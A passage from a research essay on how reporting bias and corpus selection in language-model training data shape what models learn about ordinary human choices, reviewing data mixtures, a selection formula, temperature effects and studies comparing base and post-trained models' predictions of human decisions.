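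A mother writing about getting dinner on the table will probably describe settling for "good enough" more often than a conductor's official biography will. But the link between occupation and filter score was small, and Lucy and colleagues didn't study whether people in different jobs search differently. They tested ten filters one at a time, whereas developers use several in a row, and the ten did not include FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext.

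### Books, code and papers

Developers then mix the filtered web text with other sources. The Allen Institute chose its proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on tests. This greatly increased the share of web pages about science, mathematics and software. The mixture for the main stage of training was 76.1 percent general web pages, 13.6 percent academic PDFs and 6.9 percent code. Most of the rest was mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contributed only 0.04 percent.

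That mixture has no separate source of novels, biographies or other ordinary books, possibly because books seem to help little once the web text is good enough. Li and colleagues tested a mixture in which a third of the text came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. Adding these sources improved models trained on three weaker web datasets but made a model trained on their own filtered web text slightly worse. They tested the sources only together, so books alone might have helped.

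Books make up a small share of other recent corpora. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), they were 0.66 percent of the planned mixture in the first and longest stage of training and at most 3.74 percent in any later one. Across all stages, that is about 1.2 percent of roughly 8 trillion tokens. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a model for classifying and searching text that was trained partly on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. These books rose from 0.2 percent of the first stage to 6.7 percent of the last, but made up only about 0.6 percent of the total. Such corpora therefore include Ahab and Charlotte Lucas, but they probably contain more fiction from web pages than from books.

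### The last stage of training

Many developers change the data mixture near the end of training to improve particular skills. Web text fell from 70 percent of A.X K2's first stage to about 10 percent of its last. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and search. Web text remained the largest source in both stages of that model's general training, but the second stage had a higher share of code and mathematics and added a collection of reasoning data. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggested that late mixtures may be especially influential.

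Much of this late text isn't human writing. In Olmo 3's second stage, which used 100 billion tokens, about 58 percent was synthetic, meaning mostly text that language models had written or rewritten. Another 22 percent was ordinary web pages from the top 10 percent by quality score. The largest new source of general knowledge, at 5.9 percent, began as Reddit threads. The Allen Institute picked forums on academic subjects and had a language model turn posts and replies into multiple-choice questions, which probably removed anything the threads had revealed about how their writers spent their evenings.

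Another 8 percent consisted of "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem step by step. Unlike most human text, these often record a whole search, including wrong turns and where it ended. *MidTool* (2026) describes a 20-billion-token mixture in which 9 percent of the text recorded AI agents using software tools. A predictor could learn a good deal from such records about when to stop searching, but the examples would come from other models, often working on problems with a single right answer.

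All these figures come from projects that publish their data or at least describe it. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat such choices as trade secrets, and Li and colleagues noted that even companies that let anyone download their models rarely describe the training data in detail. Some developers that don't publish their data use the same methods as the open projects. According to Penedo and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also used filters for educational content. But the leading laboratories may use many more books, or far fewer blogs, than the open projects.

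## What a predictor learns from a selected record

Writers, editors, novelists and developers all affect which behavior a finished corpus shows. A short formula gives the effect of this selection on a text predictor. Depending on what drives it, selection can leave the model's predictions about people correct or make a nine-to-one majority look like a minority.

### The selection formula

Let *a* be an act, such as taking the first acceptable flat, and let *c* be the context in which somebody chooses. Write *p*(*a*|*c*) for the real chance of the act in that context, and *s*(*a*,*c*) for the chance that such an act ends up in the corpus. Among the recorded choices in that context, the share that are *a* is

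*q*(*a*|*c*) = *p*(*a*|*c*) × *s*(*a*,*c*) ÷ Σ [*p*(*b*|*c*) × *s*(*b*,*c*)]

where the sum covers every act *b* that somebody could choose. If a single event can appear many times, as a murder does, *s* can stand for the expected number of mentions.

An ideal text predictor learns *q*, because its training penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the corpus. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this property to prove that a model trained on many people's output learns the average of their probabilities. A model that learns *q* perfectly reaches the lowest penalty even if *q* is far from what people do.

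Suppose first that *s* depends only on the context. For example, a city surveys everyone who moved last year, and one in 50 people replies, regardless of how they chose their flat. The 1/50 appears in every term of the formula and cancels, so *q* equals *p*, and the record has the right proportions even though it is missing 98 percent of the choices.

If *s* depends on the act, it doesn't cancel. In the earlier flat-hunting example, 90 percent satisficed and the rest were 20 times as likely to write about it. The share of satisficing in the text is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or 31 percent. With a corpus a thousand times larger, the model would only learn the 31 percent figure more precisely.

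The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds in the text are the real odds multiplied by the ratio of the two recording chances, here 1/20, so nine to one becomes 9/20 to one. Anyone who knew that ratio could recover the real odds by multiplying by 20, but the ratio can't be worked out from the counts alone. A record with 31 percent satisficing could arise if 90 percent of people satisficed but rarely wrote about it, or if 31 percent satisficed and everyone was equally likely to write. To tell these apart, a predictor needs other evidence, such as a survey or complaints about people who take a long time to choose.

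The problem is worst when hardly anyone records an act. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses online forums where expert users answer other people's questions. Readers who can't answer a question rarely post "I don't know", so the thread gives almost no sign of how many there were.

### When selection changes the mix of settings

Selection can also make some settings more common in text than in life. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people make 80 percent of their choices in everyday settings, where they settle for good enough 90 percent of the time, and 20 percent in expert settings, where they settle 40 percent of the time. Overall, they settle in 80 percent of cases. Now suppose that everyday settings make up only 30 percent of the record, but that every choice within a given setting is equally likely to be recorded.

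A predictor trained on this record gets both settings right. It predicts settling 90 percent of the time when the prompt is clearly about choosing a café, and 40 percent when it is clearly about a surgeon choosing a technique. If the prompt reveals no setting, the predictor has to use the corpus's mix of settings, so it predicts settling in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55 percent, of cases, when the right answer is 80 percent.

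Most prompts only partly reveal the setting. If a prompt contains a clue that is three times as common in everyday settings as in expert ones, the predictor gives 68 percent when the correct figure is 86 percent. If the clue is 20 times as common, it gives 85 percent when the correct figure is 89 percent. The error falls from 25 points with no clue to 18 and then to about 5 as the setting becomes clearer. The corpus mix influences the prediction most when the prompt is a bare request such as "choose one of these".

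### Which stages of selection do the damage

Filters that select by topic mostly change how often each setting appears. If a filter removes most writing about family life, a model may still predict such writing well when the prompt makes the subject clear, as long as enough examples remain. But a filter can also favor certain acts within a topic, and DCLM-fasttext may well do so.

Whether people think an act is worth mentioning depends on the act itself, so their records distort predictions even when the setting is clearly described. Published research distorts predictions in the same way, because researchers write up null results much less often than strong ones.

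If prolific writers choose differently from other people, a model can learn each group's habits separately when the text shows who is writing. When the text doesn't show this, the model learns a blend that gives prolific writers too much weight.

Fiction and editing fit the formula less neatly. A novelist adds acts that nobody performed, but thrillers are usually recognizable as thrillers, so a model can learn that tycoons behave differently in them than in company reports. An editor replaces one act with another, and correcting the counts would not recover the formulas Knuth discarded.

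Of the three kinds of moderation, stopping at good enough is probably the one a model learns about least accurately, because whether a case is recorded depends on the act itself and little else in the text makes up for the missing cases. Rule-keeping is also underreported, but written rules provide some of the missing evidence. The excess of ambitious people in text does less harm when the text identifies its subject as a conqueror or a champion swimmer.

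### When the context reveals the selection

The context can include signs of why someone wrote the text. For example, Karaman found that inviting hotel guests to post reviews made the reviews less extreme. If a page shows that the hotel invited its reviewers, a good predictor should assign a higher probability to moderate reviews.

The best context for eliciting information about ordinary life is a record in which people had to include everything. Respondents to a time-use survey account for all 24 hours of a day, so they have to include sleeping and washing up. A model trained on such surveys should predict plenty of sleep after the opening of a survey diary and very little after the opening of a news story. It may therefore have information about ordinary life that appears only under the right prompt.

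### Early tests: sleep, death and bananas

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether models recover facts that people rarely state. They compared real frequencies with web counts and with the scores that three early models gave to words in sentences such as "The person is ___". By their figures, an American sleeps about 28,700 times in a lifetime and dies once. Dying was 15 times as common as sleeping in the web counts, and about 3 times as common in BERT's predictions, 6 times in RoBERTa's and 22 times in GPT-2's.

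Across all the actions tested, the models' estimates were further from the real frequencies than the raw web counts were. KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for the other two models. But thinking, breathing and blinking make up about nine tenths of the real total, so this measure depends heavily on three things people do without choosing to. A sentence beginning "The person is" is also more likely to come from a news report than from a list of daily habits, so the models may have been predicting quite well for that context.

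The models' continuations of short stories were similarly dramatic. When a man received a parking ticket, two versions of GPT-2 had him arrested. Shwartz and Choi also tried using sentences about something surprisingly not happening, because these reveal what people normally expect. This usually made the models' answers slightly worse, partly because the models handled negation badly. The text contained clues to ordinary life, but these models couldn't use them reliably.

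Color makes a cleaner test because people broadly agree on the right answers. For *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers rated how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colors. Most people think of bananas as yellow, but in Google's collection of digitized books "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers mention color less often when it is predictable. A color word preceded about 20 percent of mentions of objects that can be any color, such as cars, but under 6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots. GPT-2 and similar models predicted colors that matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings.

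Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, used the same ratings to test models with up to 540 billion parameters. They asked the models what color "most" objects of a given kind are, with either zero or five worked examples. The table shows how often each source got the most typical color right, and how closely its ranking of colors matched people's ratings and the book counts (1 is a perfect match).

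| Source | Correct color | Match with people | Match with books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Largest GPT-3, no examples | 55.5% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Largest GPT-3, five examples | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Largest PaLM, no examples | 42.6% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Largest PaLM, five examples | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

For objects with one typical color, both models were right more than 80 percent of the time with five examples, compared with 44 percent for the book counts. This is good evidence that a model can learn facts that simple counts of the text get wrong.

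The examples also made a large difference. Adding them moved PaLM's predictions away from the books and toward people's ratings, without any change to the model. The examples probably made it clear that the question was about typical colors. Liu and colleagues note that the word "most" may help in the same way, since writers seldom put it before an unusual color. They also warn that the models may have memorized longer passages that state typical colors outright, which counts of two- or three-word phrases would miss.

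Color may be unusually easy to recover. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model can apply what it learns about one to the other, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look very different. They studied models that connect images with text, and looked at four things captions tend to leave out: position, number, time and what is absent. Training on more data or using larger models did not solve the problem, but asking people to write captions that included the missing information helped.

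Satisficing is probably closer to these harder cases. Stopping after looking at one kettle and stopping after looking at four flats have little in common on the surface, but both depend on what the chooser would have accepted. Children's books say that bananas are yellow, but few books say how many kettles people look at before buying one.

### Likely and unlikely events

Language models are good at recognizing events that make no sense, but worse at judging which of two possible events is more ordinary. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what. When one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models got about 96 percent of pairs right. When both were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored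 the nanny", they averaged 78 percent, compared with 95 percent for people. Larger models came closer to the human score, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still got only 84 percent right.

The explanation may be reporting bias. People write about unlikely events more often than those events happen, but almost never about impossible ones, so only the impossible ones are rare in text. But a model can also reject the laptop sentence just by learning that buyers are people or companies. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models, controlling for how closely the words were related, and found that their predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

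A model's probabilities may also understate what it has learned, because they depend on word frequency and sentence length as well as on how likely the event is. Kauf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could tell plausible sentences from implausible ones, though again less well for events that were merely unlikely. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) likewise reports that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of plausibility. If so, post-training or a well-chosen prompt could bring out knowledge that doesn't show in ordinary prediction.

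### Newer tests on everyday activities

The models in those studies are several generations old, and few of the tests concerned things people do every day. In the more recent *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,354 everyday events, each with a typical and an atypical follow-up. For example, they asked how likely someone who thanks their boss is to mean it, and how likely they are to be in tears. They put these questions to 330 Americans and to ten models in 28 configurations.

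The models generally agreed poorly with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 for both kinds of follow-up, at 0.43 and 0.51. None of the base models, which are the most direct evidence of what text prediction alone teaches, scored that high on both. GPT-5.4 with reasoning was also the only configuration that gave the same answer more than 80 percent of the time for both kinds of follow-up when the researchers moved the question into a short dialogue.

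The low agreement makes it hard to argue that current models have corrected for what people leave out. It doesn't show that the models predict too much drama, though, since they could also have made random errors or predicted too little. The human answers were noisy too, because only three people rated each item.

The same study tested whether models draw conclusions from the fact that somebody bothered to mention an event, which they would need to do to correct for selection. When a speaker said of a woman who had thanked her boss, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", people tended to conclude that she usually doesn't mean it. A plain "She meant it" didn't have this effect and, if anything, made people think she usually does. Only 6 of the 28 model configurations reliably adjusted in the right direction for both typical and atypical events, and four of these were larger models prompted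 to reason step by step. Such reasoning may therefore help a model allow for selection where its immediate predictions don't.

Time-use surveys offer a better comparison, because they measure what people do instead of what they consider likely. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, had agents based on a language model live through simulated days in Philadelphia. Without survey data, the agents' daily routines had a correlation of 0.53 with those in the American Time Use Survey. Giving them routines from that survey raised the correlation to 0.91, which is unsurprising because the same survey was used for the comparison. The improvement for a heatwave is more impressive, because the comparison came from a separate survey that the agents had not seen, and the correlation still rose from 0.35 to 0.84.

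The poor result without survey data is weak evidence of reporting bias. Those agents spent much of the day on biological needs and did almost no work, whereas a model misled by dramatic text should underestimate sleeping and eating. Their software made them act on their needs, which probably explains the error. *CityReal* (2026) ran 3,000 agents in a simulated Tokyo and closely matched Japan's time-use survey, but this result is just as hard to interpret because the method includes a stage that aligns the agents with human behavior.

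A simpler approach is to ask a model directly. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the age, earnings, family situation and other details of people like the 4,307 Americans in a time-use sample, and had them divide a day among work, leisure, personal care (including sleep), and everything else. It then compared how these details affected the time people and models gave to each activity. Claude 3.7 was closest to the human pattern, especially for work, while Qwen-2.5 tended in the opposite direction for work, leisure and personal care. This comparison tests whether a model reproduces the differences between people's days, but not whether its average day is right.

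*Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most favorable result. It scored diaries from a model with no special training on their resemblance to real survey diaries, and they did about as well as, or better than, diaries from standard statistical models fitted to survey data. Few people publish accounts of driving to work and stopping for groceries, so the model must have inferred the pattern from indirect evidence. But a trip to the shops is easier to infer from text than the moment when someone decides that a shop is good enough.

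### How the likeliest choice removes individual errors

The predictor described so far reproduces the proportions in its corpus. Developers can make it favor its most likely answers by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely answers to likely ones, and near zero the model almost always gives the most likely answer.

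Suppose that in some chess position 40 percent of players find the best move, while the other 60 percent split evenly among six different blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40 percent of the time when it samples at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales, it plays the best move 73 percent of the time. Near temperature zero it almost always plays the best move, because only 10 percent of players choose any given blunder.

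Zhang and colleagues tested this effect by training small models on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model's data to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The data included moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Near temperature zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. At temperature 1, neither beat the best players in its training data, as the theory predicts.

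Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not improve on them. Its training games contained less variety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. They add that the effect only removes errors and is no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts.

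Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same pattern with made-up facts. They simulated 100 experts who each got 20 percent of the facts right and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their writing got more than 80 percent right when it gave its most likely answer. If the experts had all made the same mistakes, the most common answer would have been wrong.

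### Averaging a selected record

The same effect can make a record of satisficing look like maximizing. Suppose 100 people each search the ten flats from the opening example in a random order. Ninety take the first flat that scores above 70, and ten see every flat and take the best, which scores 90. Four flats score above 70, so each gets about 22.5 of the satisficers, and the 90-point flat also gets all ten maximizers. A model that samples from this record picks flats that average about 80 points. A model that always gives the most likely answer picks the 90-point flat, although 90% of the people it learned from were satisficing.

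The best flat has an advantage even without the maximizers, because it passes everybody's threshold. If some people require 70 points, some 75 and some 85, it will be the most common choice. Salant and Spenkuch found that experienced chess players satisfice, so this may partly explain the chess result too. In both cases, the model only has to repeat the choice that most people agree on, and it doesn't need to search or have a goal to do that.

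Favoring the most likely answer has a different effect on the decision to stop. Suppose a story reaches the first decent flat, and the model has to continue with either "we took it" or "we kept looking". If the model learns from the real proportions, in which 90 percent take the flat, it always writes "we took it" near temperature zero. Only 31 percent take the flat in the selected record, so a model trained on that record always writes "we kept looking" at the same temperature. At temperature 0.5, it writes "we took it" 17 percent of the time. Selection that pushes a common act below half can therefore eliminate it from the model's output.

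Some of this narrowing occurs even without lowering the temperature. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that models often give the same answer when many would do, such as naming the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly. In the Olmo 3 model it examined, most of the preferences that persisted when the wording changed were already present after pretraining. Preferences that depended on the wording kept growing through post-training.

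Averaging can't correct reporting bias, because it removes only errors that differ from person to person. Satisficers who never wrote about their kettles are missing from the record, and averaging the remaining accounts can't restore them. The chess study avoids this problem because the site stores every move of every game, including the dull ones. It therefore tests averaging on a record that, unlike ordinary text, is nearly complete.

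Selection can improve a model's advice. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform all of its sources if people write more about subjects they know well. Someone who has compared forty washing machines is more likely to write about them than someone who bought the first one that fitted. A model trained on such writing may recommend a better machine than most households own, but be wrong about how those households chose theirs.

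## Whether models expect people to maximize

If text underreports people who settle for good enough, a model trained on it should expect people to maximize more than they do. Researchers can check a model's expectations by having it predict people's choices in past experiments, which recorded every choice. Most such studies test whether models expect people to be more rational than they are, and being rational is related to maximizing but not quite the same.

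### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 choices between two gambles. One such choice might be between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff over many plays, which is $5 for both of these. When the expected values differ, the classic rule of rational choice is to take the gamble with the higher one.

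Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The researchers then asked five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how strongly the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with the expected-value rule (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

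| Model | People, direct | People, with reasoning | Expected value, direct | Expected value, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at 0.48. When models reasoned first, they all predicted choices that followed expected value more closely than people's did, but when they answered directly, their predictions all followed it less closely. GPT-4o's direct-answer correlation of 0.28 is probably a little low, because the researchers took only one answer per problem from it and many from the others.

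Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes used the probabilities as given and sometimes ignored them completely. Some of the apparent irrationality therefore came from ignoring part of the question, so the direct answers were not simply a better picture of how people choose.

Four models answered both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the correlation between their predictions and people's choices for all four, but it worsened the average squared error for three. The reasoned answers were all-or-nothing, so a model could get better at predicting the majority's choice while badly underestimating how many people choose something else. For example, if 65 percent of people take a gamble and the model predicts that everyone will, it has picked the popular option but has a squared error of 0.12.

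The results were similar when the researchers instead asked what share of people would take each gamble, or told the model to choose for itself. But GPT-4o predicted less rational choices when the question was about monkeys, and those predictions were closer to what the human participants had chosen.

### A mistake that people also make

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring what people like from what they choose. They borrowed a 2017 experiment in which participants saw 47 choices made by someone else and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Choosing that candy over a pair of other candies is strong evidence, while choosing it when nothing else was on offer is no evidence.

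The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with a theory that treats the chooser as almost perfectly rational. GPT-4o's rankings, made with step-by-step reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the participants' rankings followed the theory less closely, and GPT-4o's correlation with them fell to 0.87. Even then, GPT-4o's rankings were closer to the participants' than to the theory's.

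People expect others to choose more rationally than they do themselves, and the models likewise predict more rational choices than people make. A writer who explains someone's decision usually gives a sensible reason for it, whether or not that reason influenced the decision. A language model learns from both these explanations and accounts of what people did, so it could learn how people expect others to choose as well as how they actually choose.

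In their introduction, Liu and colleagues suggest a different cause, that editing removes mistakes from the blog posts, articles and books on which models train. They do not test this explanation. They also did not ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles. Earlier research found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than they are, so a human forecaster might have made some of the same errors as the models.

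### Base models against post-trained models

All five models in that study had been post-trained, so its results can't show whether the text or the later training was responsible. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers at predicting 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games.

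In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products to a buyer, who learns over 20 rounds how far to trust the recommendations. In the negotiation game, the players haggle over a price. The other two are standard games with a fixed table of payoffs, which people played for ten rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

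At each decision, the researchers read the probability the model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", without having it write out any reasoning, and correlated these probabilities with people's choices. They dropped pairs that gave too little probability to usable answers, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly. They also ran the comparison on 2,416 games that people played only once and on 1,001 choices between lotteries. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted people better.

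| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated payoff-table games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, but post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. The lead also changed within single games. In bargaining, post-trained models led by 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

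The prompt format doesn't explain this. Base models still won by about five to one whether both versions received identical plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained version had learned. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no real difference either.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts a model from what people do toward what they approve of, because human raters reward fair and cooperative answers. But players may retaliate after an insulting offer, and sellers bluff. A single simple decision has no history to react to, so people stay closer to the textbook answer and the post-trained model predicts them well.

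That explanation fits the pattern, but the main measure shows only which model predicted better, not whether the post-trained models expected too little retaliation. The participants were also playing against language models, and in most of the games they weren't told so. The 120 pairs come from 23 model families, so they are not 120 independent comparisons. Still, base models had the advantage in every family, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

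### Text, post-training or reasoning?

Explicit reasoning has the clearest effect on how rationally models expect people to choose. In Liu and colleagues' study, models' predictions agreed with expected value less than people's actual choices did when the models didn't reason, and much more when they did. The models' training text and post-training were the same in both cases. Most likely, the models that reasoned calculated the expected value of both options and then predicted that people would choose the higher one.

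Reasoning also failed to help on a much broader test. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. It scored models on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every answer equal probability and 100 is perfect. In four comparisons, extra reasoning changed the score by between −1.4 and +1.2 points. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models too deliberate to predict people who rely on rules of thumb. Reasoning did help some newer models judge everyday events in the study by Chi and colleagues, perhaps because there was nothing to calculate in those questions.

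Post-training has a smaller effect on predicted rationality. For the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, post-trained models' predictions at 0.41, and base models' predictions at 0.28. Post-training moved the predictions closer to the equilibrium, but they still followed it less closely than people's choices did. Noise in the models' predictions could explain some of that gap. Even so, these direct answers give no sign that the models expected too much rationality.

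Post-training also makes models predict more agreement among people. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, and lowered them where people were most divided. They attribute the loss to post-training's tendency to concentrate probability on a single answer. However, they read probabilities directly from the base models but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, which may account for part of the difference.

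The case against the text itself is the weakest of the three. If edited writing had taught models that people are more rational than they are, base models should show this most clearly, since they have had no other training. Instead, base models were furthest from the equilibrium in one-shot games and best at predicting people in repeated ones. This counts against editing as the main cause but doesn't rule it out. A base model might have learned to overestimate people's rationality but do so only when it writes out an argument in the style of an economics textbook. Neither study ran the obvious test of having base models reason step by step about the gambles.

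These results support the idea that a text predictor learns a good deal of real human behavior. They give less reason to expect moderation, in the sense of keeping within rules, because base models also seem to learn retaliation and bluffing.

Models also seem to learn more from text about what people say than about what they do. In SimBench, the models predicted stated opinions and attitudes better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They did especially badly on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for gain, where even the best models often did worse than assigning every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training inhibits models from simulating people who hold disapproved views. If so, post-trained models could make people look better behaved than they are.

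### Guessing how far others will think

A game whose best move depends on what others do can also show what a model expects of people. In what economists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22. Further steps of the same reasoning lower it to 15 and on toward 0, the equilibrium.

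In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) recreated 16 versions of this game from earlier experiments with people. They described the opponents to five models from 2024 and had them play each version 50 times. All the models except Llama usually picked lower numbers than people had. The researchers concluded that these models were more sophisticated than the people and also saw their opponents as more sophisticated.

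But a player who predicts the others' guesses correctly should guess below their average. A better test of whether a model overrates people is whether it also guesses below the winning number, which is people's average multiplied by the fraction in the rules. The table compares the models' average guesses with that number.

| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Target | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
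|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| Economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

Apart from Llama, the models clearly overrated the game theorists. In one experiment with students, all four models guessed too low, but three of them guessed slightly too high against the economics students. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a summary of the version later published in a journal, attributes the models' losses to playing "too smart" against both first-year students and experienced scientists. The earlier version's figures only partly support that explanation for students. The published version used some newer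 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

The guesses are harder to interpret because the instructions told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A low guess could therefore reflect the role the model was playing. When the opponents were people with low scores on a test of careful thinking, Claude wrote that it was someone who goes with a first instinct, guessed 35, and added that it didn't want to overthink the matter. Claude could evidently write as someone who settles for good enough, but here it did so to play a person who reasons badly.

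Newer models have not mastered this game against people. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 20 models played against the recorded moves of human players. The best model won 17 percent of its games, Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 percent. Win rates depend heavily on group size (an average player in a group of six would also win about 17 percent of the time), and they don't show whether the losing guesses were too low.

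### Training on recorded choices

If models mispredict people partly because ordinary text leaves out many choices, training on complete records should help. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on it to create Centaur, scoring only the model's predictions of what participants did. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained added ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

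On participants left out of the training, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialized models. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the choice a person made. Centaur also did better than the original Llama on kinds of experiments not included in Psych-101, such as logic questions based on a law school admission test.

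Centaur is especially good at reproducing the differences between people. Huang and colleagues compared the spread of models' predictions with the spread of human answers across nine tasks from economic games and personality surveys. Centaur's predictions had 93 percent of the human spread. The leading general-purpose models had between 53 percent (Claude Opus 5) and 70 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), although both came closer than Centaur to the human average. A model that understates variety could predict where a typical flat hunter stops but fail to predict that some people take the first flat and others view all ten.

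But training on records has not produced a good all-round predictor. Centaur came 18th of 20 at predicting individuals in BehaviorBench. It scored 8.5 in SimBench, about half as much as a version of Llama with ordinary post-training. According to Science (2025), some cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur works like a human mind, since it can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. That matters less if the aim is only to predict choices, but some of these critics also doubt that its results will generalize.

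Better scores can also come from a model becoming less confident. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested 12 language models on more than 2,400 one-shot games. None predicted people as well as a standard psychological model in which players think only a few steps ahead and sometimes make mistakes. Training four of the language models on human choices improved their predictions. But when these four played the games themselves, they were less confident than before training, regardless of each game's payoffs.

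### Predicting when people stop

A person can reject the option with the higher expected value without satisficing. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50 percent chance of $12 gives up $1 of expected value. They may feel that $5 is enough, or they may have compared the two options, given extra weight to certainty, and picked the one they valued more, which is still maximizing.

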